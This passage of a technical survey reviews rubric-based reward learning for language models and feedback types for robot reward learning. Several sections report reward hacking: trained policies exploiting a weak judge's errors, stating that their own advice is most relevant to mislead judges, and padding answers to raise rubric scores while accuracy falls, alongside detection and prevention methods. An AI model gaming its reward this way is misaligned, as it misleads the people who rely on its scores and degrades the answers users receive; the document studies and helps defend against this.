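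The larger problem is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final test. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would have scored well in both. The gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, doesn't have this weakness, but it is much smaller.

A fixed list of generic criteria used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. A generic criterion such as "The response contains correct information" is reasonable, but it doesn't help the judge check whether the information is correct.

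### Criteria written by people and by models

Writing rubrics by hand is a lot of work. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had people write them for 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 expert prompts in science and maths. The rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for everyday prompts and 18.0 for expert ones, or about 49,000 criteria in total. One pairwise comparison per prompt would have taken 3,364 judgements. But a rubric can score any number of new responses to its prompt, while a comparison covers only the two that the annotator read.

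Their human-written rubrics trained better policies than rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, the win rates were 46.4% with the human rubrics and 39.5% with o3-mini's. Gunjal and colleagues found practically no difference between human and model-written rubrics (34.8% and 35.9% on HealthBench), but their model had reference answers. It seems that a model can turn an expert's answer into criteria about as well as an expert can, but does worse when it has to rely on its own knowledge.

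The gap between human-written and model-written rubrics is much larger on hard cases. *RubricBench* (2026) is a set of response pairs with human-written rubrics, selected so that superficial features often mislead judges. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%, so people using Gemini's rubrics did only a little better than chance.

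On the same benchmark, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with human rubrics, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 55.2% with no rubric. The stronger GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower with its own rubrics (60.3%) than with none (61.1%). The paper's plausible explanation is that models list qualities common to good answers, such as clarity and completeness, which two close candidates usually share, while people name what distinguishes the two.

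Human-written rubrics aren't always the best available. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for long answers to research questions. Rubrics from an automated procedure won 70% of their matches against other rubrics, those a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and human-written ones won 28%. These matches compared the rubrics themselves, though, and no one trained a policy on them.

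A bad rubric can be worse than no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models write five rubrics for each pair of responses and had GPT-5 grade the rubrics. They then measured how often each model picked the better response on 300 difficult pairs.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
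| Graded good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Graded bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The gap between good and bad rubrics comes partly from how they were graded. GPT-5 graded each rubric on how well it separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a rubric that favored the wrong response would have received a low grade. Still, the table shows that judges follow the rubrics they are given, including misleading ones.

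Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy needs only ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each one changes

log P(judge picks the right response) − log P(judge picks the wrong response)

The model that writes rubrics trains on pairs, each made up of the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. The judge learns to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before using it, and ignores those it labels misleading. Across four benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. Qwen3 gained as much as it did from using the rubrics of a model four times as large. Tulu 3 reached 70.4% with another model's rubrics, so the method closed only about a fifth of that gap.

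### Criteria inferred from comparisons

A third way to get a rubric is to infer it from preference data. Given a prompt and two responses, one of them preferred, a model can propose criteria that would explain the choice.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, had a model write rubrics for a large number of response pairs. The model wrote two kinds of criteria: hard rules, which come straight from the prompt, and principles, which describe less explicit qualities. They then had the model judge the same pair using the rubric, and discarded the rubric if the model picked the wrong response. They used the remaining rubrics to train one model to write criteria from the prompt alone and another to choose between responses using those criteria. In one test case, the prompt asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models preferred a response that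 broke the limit, but the rubric listed the limit as a hard rule and the judge applied it first.

The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% across the benchmarks, 8.4 points above the best reward model of similar size. Without this training, the same base model averaged 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. However, the trained model outputs a winner rather than a score for each criterion, so it is a pairwise judge that gives reasons.

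Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), needs far fewer pairs. A model proposes criteria for one pair, checks whether they lead to the right choice, and revises them if they don't. The method then selects a small set of criteria that differ as much as possible in meaning. After 70 pairs it had about 60 candidate criteria, which it organised under five headings and used for every prompt. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

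Qwen3-8B already scored about 74.4% with no rubric, so the 70 pairs contributed 6.5 points and the model's earlier training contributed the rest. The paper calls the result a 370,000-fold reduction in data. I would conclude more modestly that a capable judge needs very little data to learn what a particular group of annotators cares about.

Sun and colleagues treat the criteria as features and learn their weights, which removes the hand-set numbers. Their method builds a shared bank of criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs. For two responses a and b to a prompt x, it computes

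F(x, a, b) = sum over criteria i of α_i(x) × w_i × z_i(x, a, b)

Here z_i, which ranges from −1.25 to 1.25, is a judge's verdict on which response does better on criterion i, w_i is the learned weight, and α_i(x) selects the few criteria that matter for this prompt. The main part of the loss is log(1 + exp(−F)) for each pair in which a is the preferred response. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with F in place of the difference in rewards. After each round, the method finds pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right and adds criteria that distinguish the two responses in each pair.

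On *RubricBench*, this raised GPT-OSS-120B from 59.0% to 82.8%, within 0.3 points of human rubrics. The gap was wider on safety prompts, at 83.8% against 92.5% for human rubrics. Preference data is likely to be thinnest on rare, serious distinctions.

Many inferred criteria are redundant. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted criteria at random from an existing rubric dataset and retrained the reward model, and accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points. Their own method first lists the concrete differences between two responses, with quotations as evidence, and then writes a short rubric from those differences. The model that writes the rubrics needed 3,000 training examples.

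All these methods still depend on pairwise comparisons, though some need very few. If annotators preferred longer answers, the inferred rubric may reward length too, and the OpenRubrics paper acknowledges that its rubrics can inherit such biases. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, though, a developer can read the length criterion and delete it.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric's author can't foresee everything a policy will do. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies learned to praise their own responses by stating that the advice that followed was the most relevant, which misled judges. In their own example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. A response that also includes an irrelevant remark about acidic conditions still gets full marks.

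OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. At each step, it pairs responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Eight pairs yield about eight new criteria per prompt once duplicates are removed. The reward then uses both the old and new criteria.

| Measure | Human rubrics (%) | With added criteria (%) |
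|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 36.2 | 38.1 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 8 points comes from the first row. Correcting for length reduces it to 2.4 points, so much of the gain may reflect longer answers. When the model was given one response at a time instead of two, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only to 48.1%, and the Arena-Hard win rate was 51.1%, lower than with human rubrics alone. As in *Support Vector Rubrics*, comparison helps because a difference between two responses suggests a criterion that can distinguish responses.

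Rezaei and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the unlisted ones. Adding missing criteria to the list therefore tightens the bound. But the proof assumes that the judge's verdicts and the listed weights are correct, and nobody can measure the weight of criteria they haven't identified.

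### Judge errors that training finds

A judge that is right about most criteria can still provide a poor reward, because training moves the policy towards responses the judge gets wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens. The study trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts. On the untrained policy's medical responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

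The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and counted the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% during science training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

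The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. An obvious first fix would be to split criteria that have several parts into separate ones.

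HealthBench scores confirmed the damage from the weak judge, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of their gain by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect its responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned the rubric's criteria. This measure tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them.

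Other researchers are trying to detect or prevent reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a judge so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

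### Higher scores and worse answers

Even with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. They blame rubrics that mostly reward answers for including content and don't list important failures.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. It scores medical policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same language model judging both measures.

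| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. In one case, the prompt said that a baby had a fever, and the trained policy's reply ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

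The incentive to name items without discussing them existed before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recomputed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Every criterion adds the same reward per unit of weight, even though mentioning fluids is much easier than getting an emergency decision right.

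The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a response gets a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the first two criteria in the fever example form one group and the four about home care form another. A completes only the first group and gets 1.7 / 3.3 = 0.52. B completes only the second and gets 1.6 / 3.3 = 0.48, so A now wins. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

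A drawback of grouping is that a response that meets three of the four criteria in a group gets no points for them. With all the criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compares had identical rewards, so they provided no training signal. Grouping also doesn't stop a response from making up for failing one group with points from another.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of the remaining loss, and it is compatible with ProRubric's. Changing how the criteria are added up can't fully prevent a model from burying the key advice if no criterion forbids it. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and is simpler. In science,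 the single score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

The effect also depends on the task. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Language models did all the scoring, so physicians might have found a larger or smaller loss in medicine.

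### Equal weights with unequal influence

Many judges give a continuous score, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", rather than just a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that with such scores, equally weighted criteria don't have equal influence. They define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it, minus its average score for responses that don't. A clear criterion, such as a word limit, may have a larger gain than a vague one.

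Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10. Response i meets the second and third, and response j meets only the first. If the judge gives its typical scores, j comes out ahead by (30 − 20) / 3 = 3.3, although i meets more criteria. Fan and colleagues split every such difference into three parts:

reward of i − reward of j = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, here 16.7 / 3 = 5.6 in favour of i. The imbalance is −8.9, which reverses the order. The residual, zero in this example, contains the judge's deviations from its typical scores. In a test with Mistral-7B as the judge, the rewards ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

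Rescaling the criteria so that they all have the same gain can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's noise on that criterion. Switching to yes-or-no verdicts was much worse, at 31.4%, because it created many ties. Their own method keeps the continuous scores but clips extreme ones, using limits estimated from the current group of responses. It ranked responses better than the alternatives they tried.

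Fan and colleagues treat a ranking as correct if it puts the response that meets more criteria first. By that standard, B should rank first in the fever example. Their method makes the reward more accurately reflect the number of criteria a response meets, which is an improvement only if the developer wants to reward that number.

### What the checks cost

With 16 responses per prompt and 7 to 20 criteria, a judge that checks each criterion separately gives 112 to 320 verdicts each time a prompt is used in training. An ordinary reward model would compute 16 scores. Judging the whole rubric in one call, as *Rubric Dropout* does, cuts the number of calls to 16, though each call is longer.

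Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained a probe as a cheaper judge. The probe is a simple linear classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and estimates the chance that a response meets a criterion. They trained it on 500 responses, which GPT-4o had labelled on 3,766 criteria for about $2.43. At that price per response, labelling a training run the size of the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt) would cost about $750.

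On science questions, the written verdicts of a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.44 out of 1 for agreement with GPT-4o, while a probe of the same model scored 0.84. The model apparently contained the relevant information but couldn't reliably express it in writing.

| Judge used in training | Final rubric score | Judge time (hours) | Total training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter model with probe | 0.643 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
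| 8-billion-parameter model, written verdicts | 0.594 | 25.0 | 11.2 |

The policy started at 0.232, so training with either judge improved it. The probe used less than a tenth of the other judge's time, but the whole run was only about a fifth shorter because judging ran in parallel and other parts of training also take time.

The probe's higher score deserves less weight than its speed, because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the final policies, which favours a judge trained to imitate it. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answer to the untrained policy's in 72 of 100 cases, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained using the larger judge. A probe's accuracy on fixed responses was also a poor guide to its usefulness in training. Probes on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-4o slightly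 more often than the smaller probe did, but their policies scored only 0.588 and 0.506. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave nearly the maximum score to so many responses that GRPO had little difference in scores to learn from.

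## Corrections, demonstrations and statements about features

Rubrics, ratings and rankings all rely on an annotator answering a question, but people also show what they want by acting. Someone may guide a robot's arm through a whole task (a demonstration), push the arm onto a better path while it moves (a correction) or switch the robot off. A rating can be used directly in a loss function, but a push is only a force on a joint, so developers need a rule for turning it into evidence about the reward.

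### Reading an action as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one rule for all these actions. They treat each action as a choice from a set of options, where every option stands for some robot behaviour. The higher the reward of that behaviour, the more likely the person is to choose the option. If c is the chosen option, ψ(c) the behaviour it stands for and r the reward, then

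P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / [sum over all options c′ of exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))]

The constant β, called the rationality coefficient, describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never make a mistake. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
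| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point, with the same start and end |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Standing still from that moment on, or finishing the planned path |

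Only comparisons come with a record of the options the person chose from. For corrections, demonstrations and statements about features, developers have to assume what the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues extend the same reasoning to evidence that people give unintentionally. For example, a robot that enters a building and finds a spotless carpet along one route can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet.

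### One push, worked through

Suppose a robot carries a parcel to a door across a room with a rug. Its reward is g for arriving, minus 1 for every metre it travels, minus a further w for every metre on the rug. The robot isn't given g or w.

| Path to the door | Length (m) | On the rug (m) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own path | 10 | 3 | g − 10 − 3w |
| After a small push | 11 | 1 | g − 11 − w |
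| After a large push | 14 | 0 | g − 14 |

If an annotator compares the first two paths and correctly picks the second, then g − 11 − w is at least g − 10 − 3w, so w is at least 0.5. The answer sets no upper limit on w, so it fits values of 2 and 500 equally well.

Suppose the person gives the robot the small push instead. They could have pushed harder, so the second path must also be at least as good as the third, which means w is at most 3. The comparison doesn't rule out any w above 3. With β = 1, the chance of a small push is 71% if w is 2 and 12% if w is 5.

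The robot learns nothing about g from the push, because all three paths end at the door. It can learn about g from a demonstration, because the person could instead have shown it staying where it was, for a reward of 0. If they guide it along the second path, arriving must be worth at least 11 + w. Switching the robot off is harder to interpret. If someone presses the button after 4 metres, just before the rug, then stopping there (−4) must be at least as good as carrying on (g − 10 − 3w). So g is at most 6 + 3w, but the robot can't tell whether the person cares a lot about the rug or little about the delivery.

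Many methods learn less from a push because they treat it as a single comparison between the corrected path and the original one. In this example, that comparison gives only the lower limit of 0.5. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses the timing of the correction. It compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, and it uses the moment when the person stepped in to build comparisons among the robot's earlier behaviours.

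### Statements about features

Pushes, demonstrations and comparisons all concern particular trajectories. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts them with descriptive feedback, which concerns features of behaviour. For example, "states like these are bad" gives a value to every state of a certain kind, whichever trajectory it occurs in. A feature preference compares two kinds of state without giving either a number.

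Both are easy to confuse with rubrics and with HERON's ranking of reward signals, so here is one statement of each type about the delivery robot.

| Statement | Type | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| "Each metre on the rug is worth −2" | Description | The reward of one kind of state |
| "Being on the rug is worse than being on the tiles" | Feature preference | The order of two kinds of state |
| "This trip stayed off the rug" | Rubric criterion, marked as met | Part of the score of one trip |
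| "Staying off the rug matters more than speed" | Ranking of reward components | Which signal decides a comparison first |

A rubric's criteria are also general, but a judge still has to check every response against them. The ranking depends on the assumption that less time on the rug is better, which a feature preference would establish.

Descriptions can also be useful beyond the situation in which they are given. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), a description gives one of six features a value from −2 to 2, while an instruction names an action. If that action isn't available, the paper's simplest listener can only act at random, but a listener who knows a feature's value can still use it to choose among new actions. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), teachers gave more descriptions at first and more praise or criticism as their learners improved.

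### Six types of feedback on ten tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and feature preferences. Six of the ten tasks involved making a simulated robot run, walk, hop or swim, one used a robot arm and three involved driving. The reward models learned from 10,000 simulated items of each feedback type. Trained expert policies supplied the demonstrations and corrections. Training used squared error for ratings and descriptions, and the Bradley–Terry loss for the other four types. For this loss, each demonstration was paired with random behaviour.

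Descriptions and feature preferences generally produced the best policies. The clearest exception was Swimmer, a swimming robot, where demonstrations did best. Some feedback types matched the experts on three tasks, but on others, such as Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, the learned rewards were much worse for training than the true one. Across the tasks, other feedback types matched or beat comparisons, which is evidence against treating comparisons as the default.

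The success of descriptions is less impressive than it looks, because no person could have given the ones used here. The program sorted about 500,000 recorded steps into 10,000 clusters and labelled each cluster with the average true reward of its steps. Each description therefore summarises about 50 exact rewards for nearly identical steps, whereas a rating places the total reward of up to 50 varied steps on a ten-point scale. People also have no name for a cluster of joint angles and motor commands. The experiment shows that accurate rewards for single steps are very useful, as one would expect.

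The order also changed when there were fewer feedback items. Comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions deteriorated noticeably. The researchers warn that this test may be unfair to descriptions, since they sampled from the original clusters instead of making fewer, larger ones. Still, smaller budgets are closer to what a project with human annotators could afford.

The researchers then added random errors to the feedback:

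- **Ratings and comparisons** lost the most accuracy, measured by how closely the learned reward followed the true one.
- **Descriptions** were the most robust. Errors seriously harmed the resulting policies only on Swimmer.
- **Demonstrations** gave rewards that followed the true one less closely to begin with, and errors changed this less.
- **Corrections** sometimes led to better policies with moderate errors than with none. The researchers suggest that errors mostly affect pairs of similar quality, so the reward model concentrates on the clear cases.

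As with comparisons, the errors in feature preferences mainly reversed pairs with similar rewards. These findings are tentative because the errors are hard to equate across types of feedback. For demonstrations, the researchers added random numbers to recorded states and actions, which doesn't reproduce the mistakes a clumsy person makes. The paper's main text describes Half-Cheetah, a running robot, as more susceptible to errors, but the appendix describes it as more robust.

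A more accurate reward didn't reliably lead to a better policy. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, policies performed almost as well as the experts even though the learned rewards matched the true reward poorly. A developer who chooses a feedback type by the reward model's accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one.

### What combining them gained

Combining feedback types is simple in theory. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of everything the person did, with a separate β for each type, and look for rewards that make the product high. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* instead trained six reward models, put their scores on a common scale and averaged them. A second version gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty.

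On Half-Cheetah, the combination matched the best single type and clearly beat the average of the six. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than that average and sometimes worse. In preliminary runs on Half-Cheetah, every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type there, and adding them to the mixture made it worse. Averaging all available types is therefore a poor default, but researchers have to find out which type is weakest before they can leave it out.

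A person's choice of feedback type can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it with a push has implicitly judged that no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues simulated this with a robot near lava. When every possible correction led through the lava, switching off was the best response, and a robot that considered the rejected corrections became more certain that lava was bad. But if people choose the type of feedback without much thought, this inference makes the learned reward worse.

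### Choosing the question and the environment

If a robot can ask for any type of feedback, it should ask for the most informative type. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for working out the details.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern. They measured how many possible rewards remained consistent with the feedback in a small grid world. With five queries of one type, demonstrations left the fewest, because each one rules out many alternatives. Comparisons left roughly as few after 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and emergency stops still left a wide range.

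They also proved that, with unlimited error-free feedback, comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than any of the other three types. Demonstrations, for example, show that the best path is better than the rest, but not which of two mediocre paths is better. The proof assumes that any two paths can be compared, even if they start from different points, and that some of these comparisons add information the other types can't supply. It also treats a correction as a single comparison with the robot's own path. If it treated a push as a choice among all possible pushes, corrections would do better per query.

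The more useful result is that the training environment limits what feedback can reveal. In a room without a rug, no feedback of any type can reveal w, and a robot trained there may behave badly in a room with one. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), which lists every constraint on the reward that the training environments could reveal. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, and afterwards picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

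HSCOT was tested on two sets of 50 small grid worlds, with ten of each set held out. Policies trained on the resulting rewards were optimal or nearly optimal in the held-out worlds for all four feedback types. Spreading the same number of queries at random led to larger losses. Demonstrations needed the fewest environments, 4.9 on average, and emergency stops needed the most, 8.9.

HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the true reward as a formula, which no person does. Random selection is also a weak baseline. In a world with lava, for example, randomly paired trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so emergency stops were more informative than comparisons. The practical lesson is to collect feedback in varied settings before collecting more in any one setting.

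### When the assumed options are wrong

All of these methods depend on knowing what else the person could have done. Suppose the person in the earlier example has a w of 5 but can't reach far enough for the large push, so they give the small one. Because the robot assumes that the large push was possible, it infers that w is at most 3.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

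To measure the damage, they simulated people demonstrating routes through grid worlds with lava to a robot that was wrong about which routes the people could choose from. The median loss from this mistake was zero in every condition, and the average was close to zero when the person could choose the best route. Otherwise, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot considered all of the person's options and 2.06 if it missed some, where reaching the goal was worth 2. The largest single loss was 24.7.

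In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. A person who had only two bad routes to choose from picked the slightly better one. The robot's list also included several shorter routes with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long trip through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the most harmful type of error less likely. That is sensible, but assuming too many options causes the peanut mistake. They also suggest having the robot check unlikely combinations with the person, which seems safer.

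An assumed list can also miss a whole class of actions. Earlier correction methods assumed that people correct a robot by moving it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets people change the scene around the robot. A robot using the earlier methods could not learn from someone who moves a vase out of its path.

### Misjudging how reliable people are

The formula also assumes a value for β. Many developers leave it at 1 for every type of feedback, although steering a robot arm is much harder than picking the better of two clips.

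Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose again that the person has a w of 5, but this time they carelessly give the small push when they could have given the large one. The small push favours a w of 2 over the true value by 1.3 to 1 with β = 0.3, 6 to 1 with β = 1 and about 385 to 1 with β = 3. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that after a mistake, the probability of the person's choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. They therefore recommend guessing low when a good estimate isn't available.

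A better solution is to estimate β by asking people to pursue a reward the developers already know, then measuring how often they make mistakes. In simulations, the estimated β worked about as well as the true one. Estimating β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

The best feedback to ask for also depends on how reliable people are. Demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when people were reliable, but comparisons were better when they weren't. A careless demonstrator can choose any trajectory, including many that reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison limits the choice to two well-chosen trajectories. Starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons is therefore good advice only if the demonstrators are skilled.

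Ghosal and colleagues checked this with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. The study was tiny, and the researchers made demonstrations harder than comparisons by design, so it shows that the method can work but not how much β varies in ordinary use. Calibration may also be hard outside a simple game, because it requires people to pursue someone else's goal as if it were their own.

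### Features that people can't name

Descriptions require much less physical skill than demonstrations, but they can only mention features that someone has thought of. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tested how much a list of features can miss. Fifteen licensed drivers compared simulated manoeuvres, and the researchers predicted their choices using a reward built on four hand-written features (lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car). Adding one feature that a neural network learned from each driver's answers improved accuracy for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four features already predicted best.

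So most of these drivers cared about something missing from the list, even in a task as familiar as driving. They couldn't have described it using those four features, but they could have expressed it through comparisons, because people can prefer one manoeuvre to another without knowing why.

Robots can also learn missing features from people. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people teach the robot one new feature at a time, using examples specific to that feature, before it learns how much each feature matters. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) learns a reward from all three types of feedback without predefined features. This avoids relying on a badly chosen list of features, but the reward then lacks named weights that a person could read and correct.

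The two human studies, by Katz et al. and Ghosal et al., involved 22 people in total, and neither compared all the feedback types. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six but left tests with real annotators and language models to future work. Its results are a reason to try other types of feedback on a robot, but they don't establish which type would work best with people.

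## How the cost and reliability of feedback are measured

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, each reward model learned from 10,000 items of simulated feedback. People would need to do far more work to produce 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 comparisons, so the equal numbers seem fair only because a program produced the feedback. Whether one kind of feedback requires fewer resources than another therefore depends on what researchers count, such as items or human effort.

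### Four measures of efficiency

Papers use the word "efficiency" for at least four measures:

- how many answers people give
- how many items they have to read or watch
- how long they spend
- how good the trained policy is for a fixed budget

In a hypothetical case, 600 comparisons, 400 ratings or 120 rankings of five items all lead to equally good policies. After reading the items, a person needs 2 seconds to choose between two, 10 seconds to rate one and 40 seconds to rank five.

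| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings | Rankings of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 600 | 400 | 120 |
| Items read | 1,200 | 400 | 600 |
| Time, if an item takes 2 seconds | 60 minutes | 80 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Time, if an item takes 1 minute | 20.3 hours | 7.8 hours | 11.3 hours |

Rankings need the fewest answers, and ratings need the fewest items. Comparisons take the least time for two-second clips, but ratings are faster when an item takes more than 3.5 seconds to read, so a result from robot clips may not hold for long written answers.

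The result of comparing policies at a fixed budget depends on the unit chosen for the budget. In this example, only the rankings reach the target with 120 answers, only the ratings do with 400 items, and only the comparisons do with an hour of short clips.

Studies usually set the feedback budget as a number of answers, which can mislead because 100 separate comparisons require reading 200 items, while 100 ratings require reading only 100. Kharyal and colleagues note this about their tests of R4, which gave rating and comparison methods the same number of answers. Matching the number of items instead would have halved the number of labels for the comparison methods, while matching the information that the answers could carry would have increased it several times over.

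Counting answers leaves out some costs. Stating a price takes people slightly longer than just choosing, and HERON mainly reduces the number of training runs needed.

### Bits per answer

An answer chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits of information.

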